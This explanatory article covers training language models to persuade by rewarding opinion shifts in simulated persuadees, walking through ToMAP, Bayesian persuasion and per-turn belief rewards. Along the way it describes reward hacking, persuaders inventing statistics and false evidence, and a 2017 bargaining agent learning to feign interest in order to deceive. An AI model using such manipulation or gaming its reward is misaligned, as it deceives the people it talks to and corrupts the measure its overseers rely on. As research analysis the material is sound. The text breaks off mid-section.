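# Training persuasive language models on simulated audiences

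## What is a simulated audience, and why train a persuader on one?

Developers can train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change people's opinions. Since 2025, several research groups have done this without human listeners by having the model argue with other language models that play the people it is meant to convince. The model in training earns a score when it persuades them. It is called the *persuader* (some authors write "sender"), and the person it tries to convince, or the model playing that person, is the *persuadee* (or "receiver"). A *simulated audience* is one or more language models that play persuadees and whose reactions the developers score.

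*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) describes a typical training round between a persuader, Alice, and a persuadee, Bob. Alice receives a claim and an instruction to win Bob's complete support for it. Bob starts with a negative opinion of the claim and an instruction to weigh the quality of Alice's arguments. The training program asks Bob to rate his agreement with the claim before and after the conversation, using five answers that run from "Disagree" to "Agree". In a sample conversation, Alice argues that the office of US vice president carries significant costs, and Bob replies that the office is crucial to a smooth transition of power. The *opinion shift* is Bob's stated agreement after the conversation minus his stated agreement before it, so a move from "Disagree" to "Partly Disagree" is a positive shift. The shift, after some rescaling, becomes Alice's reward, which is negative if Bob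 ends up disagreeing more. Because language models sometimes agree with both a statement and its opposite, Han and colleagues ask Bob about both and combine the answers.

The instructions describe Bob only as a sensible AI agent. Other developers give the persuadee a *persona*, a description of a person (biography, demographics, views) for the model to play. The charity prompt in *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) tells a model to follow its persona, pretend it knows little about the charity Save the Children, and begin with little willingness to donate. Its possible moves include attacking the organisation's credibility and pleading personal choice. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, write a hidden psychological profile for each persuadee. A persuadee may resist because the proposal threatens its sense of who it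 is or because it dislikes being pushed, and the persuader has to work out the reason from the conversation.

### How a reward changes the persuader

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a program scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It relies on variation between outputs. A language model draws each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt yields a different argument on each try. Liu and colleagues let their persuader hold four separate conversations from the same starting scenario. The training algorithm compares each conversation's score with the average of the four, then adjusts the persuader's internal numbers to make the words it used in the better conversations slightly more probable and those in the worse ones slightly less. Nobody has to specify what a good argument looks like. But if the final outcome is the only score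 and all four conversations end alike, the algorithm can't learn anything from comparing them. This happens when the persuadee never changes its mind, and also when it is always persuaded.

A second term keeps the persuader close to the original model. The algorithm compares the persuader's word probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original and subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference. Without a restraint like this, a model can start producing text that scores well but no longer resembles ordinary language.

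In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) treat the persuadee as part of the environment and update only the persuader's parameters. Because the persuadee does not change, a trick that works on it early in training will still work at the end, and the persuader has the whole training run to find it.

How much this matters depends on what the reward measures. An *outcome-only reward* measures only how far the persuadee moved, so a sound argument and an invented statistic receive the same reward if each moves Bob by one step. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its intended purpose. A clear example would be a persuader finding a phrase that reliably makes Bob answer "Agree", whatever the claim.

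### Why developers use simulated people

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work published up to October 2025, lists uses people want from persuasive models, including messages in favour of vaccination, help with giving up smoking and appeals for charity. It also covers machine-written propaganda, chatbots that shifted voters' preferences, and an experiment in which models made up plausible statistics, as instructed, and changed more minds with them than ordinary human arguments did. Fraud is another concern. Liu and colleagues test their persuader in five fields, including financial advice, where a swindler could also use a model that is good at winning over hesitant clients.

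Whatever the purpose, training needs a very large number of scored reactions. Han and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 128 conversations each, or 25,600 in total. Each step took about 400 seconds on five graphics processors, so the run took roughly 22 hours. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paid 1,285 people to talk to one another about a donation, and needed two months to collect 1,017 conversations. At that pace, collecting 25,600 would take more than four years.

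The developers also could not gather the human reactions in advance, because the persuader argues a little differently after every adjustment, and reactions to the earlier version become less and less informative about the current one. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) studied a form of this problem in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*. They recorded 87,000 decisions by 245 people who judged hotels from reviews chosen by a bot, and then tried to predict how other people would respond to bots with different strategies. Adding simulated decision-makers to the human data improved the predictions, by 7.1 per cent in the hardest cases. They give the usual reason for using simulation, which is that human data of this kind is costly and laborious to collect.

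A program can also erase a simulated persuadee's memory, restore its original opinion and run the scenario again, as the comparison of four attempts requires. No budget would make this possible with human participants, because hearing the first pitch changes them before they hear the second.

Ethics is another reason to use a simulated audience. The messages a persuader samples during training can include manipulative ones, and training on people would expose thousands of them to those attempts. Han and colleagues advise against experiments that hide from people that an AI is persuading them, because the change of opinion may be irreversible. Cheng and You hired 45 people, but only to read finished transcripts and judge the simulated receiver's decisions.

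### From haggling programs to general persuaders

The idea of practising on an artificial partner is older than today's chatbots. Researchers applied reinforcement learning to persuasive dialogue as early as 2014, and in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook applied it to bargaining. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had a private set of values for the items, totalling ten points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate the human bargainers. They then froze one copy as a practice partner and trained another against it, through 4,086 simulated conversations, to score as many points as possible. They froze the partner because, when both copies learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language. The trained agent beat its practice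 partner by 7.1 points to 4.2.

Persuading someone to donate to charity became the standard task for research on persuasion proper. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one participant tried to persuade another to give part of a small payment to Save the Children, and 54 per cent of the persuadees gave something. Later systems used the recorded conversations. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) applied reinforcement learning to them, mainly to stop the persuader from repeating or contradicting itself. Another system from those years, described in the survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), learned from a reward with five hand-designed parts, including politeness, coherence and the avoidance of repetition. Most of those parts concern the persuader's own wording. Rewarding a persuader for changing a listener's mind requires a listener, and no convincing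 artificial one existed yet.

Political scientists developed a way to simulate an audience, though for a purpose other than training persuaders. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 short first-person backstories based on real participants in American surveys (for example, a young, upper-class, conservative man) and had it answer as those people. They called the result a "silicon sample". When 2,873 people judged word lists describing Republicans and Democrats, they thought humans had written 61.7 per cent of the human-written lists and 61.2 per cent of the machine-written ones. Simulating 15,626 voters cost 75 dollars, or about half a cent each, and this low price was part of the appeal. Argyle and colleagues claimed that the model matched groups of people, but said it could not be assumed to simulate a particular individual.

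Researchers on argument and dialogue soon borrowed the technique. In *Audience Persona Knowledge-Aligned Prompt Tuning Method for Online Debate* (2024), Chan, Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate personas of people who might hear a debate, such as a linguist and a cultural preservationist for a debate about a single world language. They used these personas to help a smaller model predict which arguments would have an impact, but did not train a persuader on them. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) did train a charity persuader with reinforcement learning. It could address a sceptical user's doubts, while other agents kept telling sad stories.

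General persuaders, which argue for almost any claim, first appeared in 2025. Cheng and You used about 2,700 claims from debate sites and earlier persuasion research to train a small model to move a fixed receiver along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Han and colleagues were working on *ToMAP* at the same time. Some research still uses the older tasks. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) returns to donations, with donors played by a model and a reward that takes changes of mind into account. It leaves trials with real users to future work.

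### What the persuader learns from a stand-in

The persuader learns whatever works on the simulated persuadee, which helps with people only to the extent that they respond the same way. The 2017 bargaining agent was an early case where people responded differently. Training raised its score against its practice partner from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent had learned to hold out, rephrasing the same demand turn after turn. The practice partner tended to give in, but people often walked away, even though this earned them nothing, and the share of conversations ending in a deal fell from 76.5 to 67.3 per cent. Lewis and colleagues attributed the failure to the simulated partner, which did not capture this human reaction. Their agents also learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could "concede" them later, though nobody had designed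 the agents to deceive.

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulated persuadee's opinion changes match those of real people. One way to lack it is *credulity*, which means changing one's opinion more than people do after the same message, or changing it for a worthless argument. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), plain language-model persuadees shifted their beliefs in response to trivial arguments. *Sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, probably contributes to this. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that even weak models playing the user were highly effective at getting a chat assistant to take a side on a question where it had held no opinion. A persuadee can also lack fidelity by changing its opinion about as much as people do but for different reasons.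 According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), people are swayed more by novel content and assertive language, while models are swayed more by closeness to the topic and surface formatting.

Models have become better stand-ins for survey respondents since 2022, but they still have limits. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure a model's accuracy by how many randomly chosen people it would take for their pooled answers to come equally close to the true result. The best of sixteen models was as accurate as 23 people on older surveys and 49 on polls taken after its training. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that a simulated population can get the percentages right on every question even if its members hold combinations of views that no real person holds. This is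 a serious problem for a persuader, which argues with one person at a time. Both teams also measured existing opinions, whereas persuasion training depends on how opinions change.

Developers can partly check whether a persuader has over-specialised by testing it on a *held-out persuadee*, a simulated persuadee run on a model that the persuader was not trained against. Han and colleagues trained against a model from the Qwen family, then tested against Llama and Phi models, from other companies. Success on such a test makes it unlikely that the persuader has merely learned the quirks of one model, but it could still have learned quirks that the models share. Models share many quirks when answering surveys. Bang and colleagues found that all sixteen models combined were worth 25 people, barely more than the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points,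 the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. If models' reactions to arguments overlap to a similar extent, a persuader could do well on every held-out model and still fail to persuade people.

*Transfer to people* means that gains measured on simulated persuadees also appear with humans. Only an experiment on people can show whether this happens. The survey by Noels and colleagues includes only studies that report an effect on human attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, so it would exclude a study that tested a persuader only on other models.

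## How is a change of opinion turned into a reward, and what does training on it gain?

The simplest way to measure a change of mind is to ask the persuadee. After each of Bob's turns, ToMAP, the system that Han and colleagues built, converts his stated attitude into a rating from 0 ("Disagree") to 4 ("Agree"). Other developers count the votes of a simulated audience, and Liu and colleagues infer a persuadee's attitude from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". ToMAP's reward can be worked out by hand, which makes it easier to see what kind of persuasion it rewards.

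### From two ratings to one score

Bob rates both the claim and its opposite. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote these pairs in advance, using topics from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and two other collections. If Q is the claim and s′ is Bob's rating, his agreement score S is:

S = 0.5 + (s′(Q) − s′(not Q)) / 8

The difference between the two ratings ranges from −4 to 4, so the score ranges from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support). Changing either rating by one step changes the score by 0.125.

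If Bob answers "Agree" to both statements, the ratings cancel out and he scores 0.5, the same as someone who is neutral about both. A persuadee therefore can't reach a high score by agreeing with everything. But Bob normally starts out opposed to the claim, so his score still rises towards 0.5 if Alice merely makes him more agreeable in general. A real move towards neutrality raises it in the same way, so the score can't be used to tell the two apart.

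### Rewarding a change in the score

The program compares Bob's scores before and after each exchange, which consists of one argument from Alice and one reply from Bob. Han and colleagues found it difficult to train on whole conversations, so they treat every exchange as a separate task. As a result, Alice isn't rewarded for effects that appear in later exchanges. A question that uncovers Bob's real worry might make her next argument much stronger, but she gets no reward for asking it unless it also changes his opinion immediately.

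To get the reward, the program divides a rise in the score by the room that was left above the old score, and a fall by the old score itself:

- reward for a rise = (new S − old S) / (1 − old S)
- reward for a fall = (new S − old S) / old S

Suppose Alice argues that a city should ban cars from its centre. At first Bob partly disagrees that the city should impose the ban (a rating of 1) and partly agrees that it should not (a rating of 3), so his score is 0.5 + (1 − 3)/8 = 0.25. Alice's argument leaves him neutral about both statements (2 and 2), which raises his score to 0.5. This is a rise of 0.25 out of a possible 0.75, so Alice's reward is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. If her next argument annoys Bob and he returns to his old ratings, his score falls by 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, so her reward is −0.5 and she loses more than she gained.

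The same quarter-point move is worth very different amounts at different points on the scale:

| Old score | Reward for a rise of 0.25 | Reward for a fall of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | not possible |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 1 | not possible | −0.25 |

Han and colleagues chose this scaling because they expect agreement to be harder to raise once it is high. Alice therefore earns three times as much for moving Bob from 0.75 to full support as for moving him from 0.25 to neutrality. The penalty for lowering his agreement is largest when it is already low. Bob starts below the midpoint, where a fall in agreement loses Alice more reward than an equal rise earns her. The reverse is true above the midpoint, so the reward favours caution while Bob is opposed and bolder arguments once he is half convinced.

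Results from Cheng and You raise doubts about the reasoning behind the scaling. Their simulated persuadees generally moved further when they began with medium or high confidence in a claim than when they began with low confidence. If Bob behaves the same way, the scaling gives Alice the most reward for the changes in opinion that are easier to produce.

Han and colleagues add four smaller terms to the reward, each multiplied by 0.1. Two concern the layout of Alice's output, and a third penalises arguments longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fourth penalises repetition, but only weakly. Alice would lose 0.09 for copying an earlier argument word for word, but any rise in Bob's score adds at least 0.125, so she would still gain reward overall if the copied argument raised his score.

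None of the terms measures whether an argument is true. Alice's instructions forbid unverified information, but the program does not check whether she follows them. The lack of a check matters a great deal in simulated courtrooms, where a persuader can invent evidence.

### Predicting the persuadee's objections

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Han and colleagues argue that language models use it poorly when they persuade, and tend to repeat their case instead of responding to the listener. ToMAP (Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader) tries to correct this by adding two kinds of information to Alice's prompt.

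One is a list of objections that Bob might hold. The persuader model proposes ten reasons for believing the opposite of its own claim, ranked by strength, and three of them go into the prompt. In the debate about the US vice presidency, they include that the vice president is first in line to succeed the president and can break tied votes in the Senate. Han and colleagues checked whether such objections were realistic by comparing them with the persuadee models' own reasons. The two sets were about 74 per cent similar in meaning by an automatic measure. That figure is hard to interpret, because any two reasons on the same side of a debate will have something in common.

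The other addition is an estimate of how strongly Bob holds each objection. In the same debate, the prompt puts his agreement at 7 out of 8 for the point about succession and 4 out of 8 for the point about tied votes, so Alice can see where he is less certain. A small classifier makes these estimates from the conversation so far. Han and colleagues trained it on about 25,000 answers that their training persuadee gave in an earlier run. It picked the persuadee's exact answer out of five 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4o on the same task and 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

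### What ToMAP gained

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Han and colleagues presented results for two small persuaders, one from the Qwen family of models and one from the Llama family, each with three billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Both trained against the same persuadee, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average opinion shift over three sets of topics after three turns each, with the agreement score expressed as a percentage. A shift of 12.5 points equals one step on one of Bob's two ratings.

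| Persuader | Against Qwen2.5-7B (training persuadee) | Against Llama 3.1-8B (held out) | Against Phi-4 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, before training | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning alone | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
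| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 |

Against the training persuadee, reinforcement learning alone nearly doubled the shifts, and the added information raised them further. The trained persuaders also outperformed much larger models that had no special training in persuasion, including DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Imitation helped much less. When Han and colleagues trained the same small models on 5,000 conversations in which the persuader had succeeded, the average shift across all the persuadees rose by less than one point.

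Even in the best results, the persuadee moved on average only from opposing a claim to being neutral about it. Qwen2.5-7B, the persuadee, started with an average score of about 30 per cent across the three sets of topics and ended at about 49 per cent with the Qwen version of ToMAP and about 54 per cent with the Llama version.

Results against the held-out persuadees were more mixed. Reinforcement learning alone made the Qwen persuader worse against Phi-4 on every set of topics, with the shift on ChangeMyView topics falling from 19.44 to 16.28. The same training improved the Llama persuader against Phi-4 by more than nine points. Both persuaders trained with the same reward and against the same persuadee, so neither factor alone can explain the difference. The Qwen persuader also improved against Llama, which is evidence against the explanation that practising on a Qwen persuadee taught it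 tricks that work only within the Qwen family. The difference may also be due to chance, because each score comes from three tests of the same trained model, which do not show how much a second training run would differ.

ToMAP's extra information reversed the Qwen persuader's decline against Phi-4, but left it only half a point above where it had started. Han and colleagues report that ToMAP beat plain reinforcement learning in 13 of 18 comparisons. It won all six against the training persuadee, but only seven of the twelve against held-out persuadees. This may be because the classifier learned to predict attitudes from Qwen2.5-7B's answers, so when Alice argues with a Llama model, her prompt still describes the attitudes a Qwen model would probably have.

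The persuadees can react very differently to the same claim. ToMAP argued to all three that a 15-dollar minimum wage would increase unemployment and hurt small businesses. Qwen's score rose by 0.375, and Phi-4's did not change. Llama countered with research on employment after wage increases, and its score fell by 0.25.

Han and colleagues also tested the Qwen persuader on two larger models. The average shift against Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 2.5 points before training to 7.7 with reinforcement learning alone and 12.1 with ToMAP. Against GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 4.8 to 10.9 with reinforcement learning alone and 10.8 with ToMAP, so ToMAP's extra information did not increase the shift there.

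ToMAP's benefit was clearest in long conversations with the persuadee used in training. When Han and colleagues extended the debates from three turns each to ten, ToMAP's gains kept growing, while those of the persuader trained by reinforcement learning alone levelled off and then shrank. By the tenth turn, ToMAP was 10.6 points ahead of that persuader and 11.9 points ahead of the untrained model, so reinforcement learning alone was only about one point better than no training. Repetition probably contributed, because this persuader repeated itself more in the later stages of training, and hearing the same argument again gives a listener little reason to change their opinion further.

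### Does the persuader understand its listener?

Han and colleagues attribute ToMAP's success to its awareness of the opponent. According to GPT-4o's labels of the tactics in the arguments, ToMAP made more concessions than the untrained model, appealed more to common ground, answered more objections in advance and used less rhetoric. During training, the private notes it wrote before each argument grew longer, while the arguments stayed about the same length.

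Experiments that removed parts of the system show that the two additions depend on each other and on training. Giving the information to the untrained Qwen persuader changed its average shift from 8.4 points to 8.2. Training with the list of objections but without the attitude estimates produced smaller shifts than training with no extra information (15.6 points against 17.4 on ChangeMyView topics). The list may distract Alice if she can't tell which objections Bob holds. She didn't need precise knowledge of his views, though. When Han and colleagues replaced the estimates with Bob's actual answers, the average shift rose only from 19.2 points to 19.4.

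Effective persuasion doesn't always require this kind of modelling. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares adults with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In controlled tasks, o3 showed no evidence of a human-like ability to plan around what another person thinks, but it was highly effective at persuading people. Some of its success depended on the targets, who varied in how cooperative they were and how easily rhetoric swayed them. A persuader can therefore do well with a style that suits many listeners. ToMAP's gains show that information about a persuadee helps to persuade them, but its uneven results elsewhere give little reason to think it learned to model listeners in general.

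### What the human check tested

The reward depends entirely on Bob's own statement of his opinion, so Han and colleagues checked these statements against human judgement. They selected 100 conversations between the Qwen version of ToMAP and Qwen2.5-7B, 20 for each of Bob's five possible final answers. Human experts inferred Bob's attitude from the dialogue alone and chose the same answer as Bob in 78 per cent of cases.

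Because each answer appeared equally often, a guesser would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the readers' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.78 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.725. This is good agreement, and it rules out the serious fault of Bob continuing to argue against a claim while privately rating it "Agree". If that had happened, Alice could have learned to raise the rating without affecting the conversation.

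But the experts were judging whether Bob sounded convinced, and nobody measured whether Alice's arguments changed the experts' own minds. A persuadee that gave in to a weak argument and clearly said so would pass this test. The evidence therefore doesn't establish Han and colleagues' conclusion that people and language models judge persuasion in much the same way. Their other defence of the measure is stronger. Language models already answer customers and review academic papers, so some users want to persuade the model itself, and its stated opinion is the outcome they care about.

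### Bayesian persuasion

Cheng and You (ICLR 2026) start from an economic theory of how one party can influence another by controlling what it learns. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor facing a judge. The judge wants the correct verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge is *Bayesian*, meaning she revises her beliefs in exact proportion to the strength of the evidence, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

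The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report the result honestly. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge knows the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

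The judge reasons correctly throughout. Her beliefs still average out to the 30 per cent she started with, since she is 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40. But the investigation doesn't help her, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. The theory thus describes how someone can influence a rational person without lying, by carefully choosing what that person gets to find out.

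Cheng and You use language models as both persuader and persuadee. They tell the persuader that it is a fully rational agent whose only means of influence is information, and that the persuadee is a Bayesian decision-maker that knows the persuader wants to influence it and is "not naive or easily manipulated". The persuader's reward is the raw increase in the persuadee's support on the seven-point scale, so a move from 2 to 3 earns the same reward as a move from 6 to 7. The reward does not depend on whether the claim is true.

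This arrangement omits an important assumption of Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal what the investigation finds. Cheng and You's persuader conducts no investigation and can write anything. In one sample conversation, DeepSeek-R1 supports its case with exact figures on prison sentences, attributing some of them to a 2017 university study. The persuadee calls the statistics "particularly striking" but cannot check them. The persuadee's instructions even include a sentence it could read as an assurance that the persuader uses information objectively. Cheng and You say that their framework concerns truthful persuasion, but the reward does not enforce truthfulness.

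*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* raises a related objection to earlier work on Bayesian persuasion with language models, which often assumes that both sides already know how the persuader has committed to disclosing information. In the paper's alternative, the persuader makes this commitment openly during the conversation by describing the types of speaker it might be.

### Are the persuadees rational, and are people?

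Cheng and You asked their 45 human readers whether the persuadee's changes of opinion were reasonable. The readers approved of the direction of the change in 77 per cent of 149 assessments after the first message, and in 85 per cent after the third. They rated its size at about 5 on a seven-point scale from very unreasonable to very reasonable. This goes a little further than the check on ToMAP, because the readers assessed the change as well as the final opinion. But they were still only observers, and the persuader in every conversation was DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell from the study how reasonably the persuadee responds to persuaders trained to change its opinion.

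A perfectly rational persuadee might also be a poor substitute for a person. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several equations for how people depart from Bayesian reasoning. In one, a person moves only part of the way from their old belief to the one the evidence supports.

The prosecutor's example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the judge updates only half as far as a Bayesian would. When the investigation points to guilt, her belief rises from 30 per cent to 40 instead of 50, so she acquits, and the investigation that was best for a Bayesian judge produces no convictions. To bring her to 50 per cent, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring a Bayesian to 70, and the best such investigation leads her to convict about 43 defendants out of 100.

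Training against a wider range of listeners appears to help a little. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade several kinds of simulated decision-maker. On average, these models changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models trained only against Bayesian decision-makers. The advantage persisted when the listener was GPT-5-mini, a larger model. All of these listeners were simulated, so the gain does not show that the equations describe how real people respond.

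### What training a strategic persuader gained

In the original experiments, Cheng and You trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against the larger Llama 3.1-8B. They tried two algorithms. GRPO compares each of several attempts with their average, while PPO compares each attempt with a second network's prediction. The table shows the average increase in support after three rounds, in points on the seven-point scale.

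| Persuadee | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (training persuadee) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B (held out) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (held out) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training produced a large relative improvement against the training persuadee, but the absolute gain was only 0.17 points, equivalent to moving the persuadee one extra step in about one conversation out of six. Training brought the small model close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.44, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.27 without any special training. With a single message, the trained persuaders raised Llama 3.1-8B's support by only 0.03 points on average.

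Cheng and You believe that the persuader learned to provide more information and to calibrate its claims better. Their sample conversations also fit a simpler explanation, that longer messages may have scored better whether or not their contents were correct. In one conversation, the claim is that ice melts when sufficiently heated, and the persuadee begins by declaring itself neutral, which few people would do. The untrained persuader writes one paragraph and has no effect. The two trained versions write four or five paragraphs each, and the persuadee starts to lean towards agreement. One of these longer messages wrongly states that the melting point of ice rises as the ice gets warmer, yet the persuadee replies that the explanation has increased its confidence. Two hand-picked examples are not enough to establish what the persuader learned in general.

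Cheng and You cite the gains against Mistral and Qwen as evidence that the persuader did not "purely" learn to exploit Llama, the model it trained against. The gains support that limited claim, because something the persuader learned from Llama also worked on Mistral. When the persuader trained with PPO, its improvement against Mistral was about twice as large as against Llama. Against Qwen the improvement was much smaller, at 0.06 or 0.07 points, and on ChangeMyView topics the trained persuaders did slightly worse than the untrained one.

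Mistral is also a weak test of skill because even the untrained persuader could easily sway it. One message from that persuader raised Mistral's support by 1.21 points. Over three rounds, the untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.34 points, further than DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 200 times the persuader's size, moved Llama. In these experiments, the choice of listener affected the score much more than the training did.

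## Can each turn of a conversation be rewarded separately?

Scoring each exchange separately, as Han and colleagues do, gives no reward to a question that helps only later in the conversation. Scoring only the end of the conversation can reward that question, but it doesn't separate helpful messages from harmful ones. Suppose a persuader talks to a hesitant client for six turns and the client agrees. The training algorithm then makes all six of the persuader's messages more likely, including one that annoyed the client and nearly ended the conversation. If the client refuses, it makes all six less likely, including a good question.

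*Credit assignment* means working out which actions deserve the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment or closely related methods for language models. Poor credit assignment can leave a model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on role-played social tasks such as negotiation and persuasion, and a judge model scored out of ten how well it met its goals. The model scored 6.76 before reinforcement learning, and 5.61 after training in which every message received the final score of its conversation. They also had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much each message had contributed. Training on those ratings instead raised the score from 6.76 to 7.21.

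A persuader rewarded only for the final outcome also learns nothing from a group of conversations that all end the same way. *DAPO* (2025) describes the same difficulty in mathematics training, when a model gets every attempt right. Its solution is to discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. This takes a lot of computation in persuasion, where every discarded attempt is a conversation of several turns between two models. When Liu and colleagues trained a persuader on final outcomes alone, it could learn nothing from 21 per cent of the groups, and the share had reached about 35 per cent by the end of training.

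### Measuring belief after each reply

Their alternative, PROBE-RPO, measures the persuadee's views during the conversation. After each reply, the program copies the persuadee's prompt and the conversation so far, then asks the copy three yes/no questions: whether the persuader has understood what worries the persuadee, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the persuadee feels more open to the proposal than before. The program records the probabilities that the copy assigns to "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy. The questions can't influence the conversation because they never enter it.

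For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". If these are 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.7. The average over the three questions is the belief score B, which runs from −1 to 1, and the reward for a turn is half the change in B:

turn reward = (B after the reply − B before it) / 2

Using the change means that the persuader earns nothing for a persuadee who was receptive from the start. Suppose B rises from −0.8 to 0.4 over three turns, either steadily or with a setback in the middle:

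| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady path, B | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Steady path, reward | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Uneven path, B | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Uneven path, reward | | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The totals are equal because every intermediate value of B is added once and subtracted once. Only the first and last values remain, so the total is (0.4 − (−0.8))/2 = 0.6. A persuader therefore can't get extra reward by prolonging the conversation, or by upsetting the persuadee and winning it back.

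This protection depends on counting falls in belief as well as rises. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) uses a related reward for the game Twenty Questions. The model earns a reward whenever an answer raises the probability it gives to the secret word, but is not penalised when the probability falls. Leaving out the penalty made training more stable. Without the penalty, the uneven path above would earn 0.9 and the steady one 0.6. Twenty Questions also has a correct answer, so a rise in belief is progress towards the truth, whereas in persuasion B rises when the persuadee moves towards whatever the persuader wants.

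Liu and colleagues add the turn rewards to a larger reward for the persuadee's final decision. Full acceptance is worth 3 points, and conditional acceptance, where one outside item such as a price quote still needs checking, is worth 1. An undecided ending is worth -1 and a refusal is worth -3. A judge model then adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the persuader's style. In the main version, the turn rewards have a weight of 0.5, so the rise in the example adds 0.3 to the total.

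### Which message gets the credit?

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager has to convince a senior scientist to register a study plan in advance and repeat an experiment before submitting an important paper. The scientist's persona resists pressure. The persuader first asks about the reason for the concern, and B stays at −1. It then presents the extra work as a matter of credibility instead of bureaucracy, with almost no effect. In the third turn, it proposes a 30-day plan without forms or committees, and B rises sharply to 0.45. In the fourth, it lets the scientist set the terms, and B reaches 0.94. The scientist accepts in the fifth turn.

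The opening question earned no turn reward. In training, however, PROBE-RPO subtracts the group's average for each turn from the turn rewards, then credits each message with the results from that point to the end of the conversation. A question like this one would therefore get some credit for the jump two turns later, which it would not get under Han and colleagues' scheme.

The second message would also get part of it, whether or not it helped. Zhang warns against treating this kind of signal as a measure of what an action caused. To measure that, a developer would have to go back to the point before a message, replace it with a different one, and compare how the conversations end. This is feasible with a simulated persuadee, but testing every message would require many more conversations. Reading the three answers adds only about 14 per cent to the persuadee's reply time and requires no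 additional model.

Measuring immediately after each reply may also have a drawback. Yu and colleagues compared training on ratings made with the whole conversation in view to training on ratings made from only the history up to each message. The first produced a score of 7.81 and the second 6.69, slightly below the model's starting point. The three questions in PROBE-RPO are also limited to the conversation so far, although crediting each message with later rewards restores some of the hindsight.

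### What the turn rewards gained

Liu and colleagues trained a persuader with four billion parameters against Qwen3-14B and tested it against the same model in 120 new scenarios. The scenarios ranged from medical protocols to family disputes, with up to ten turns each. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in each decision.

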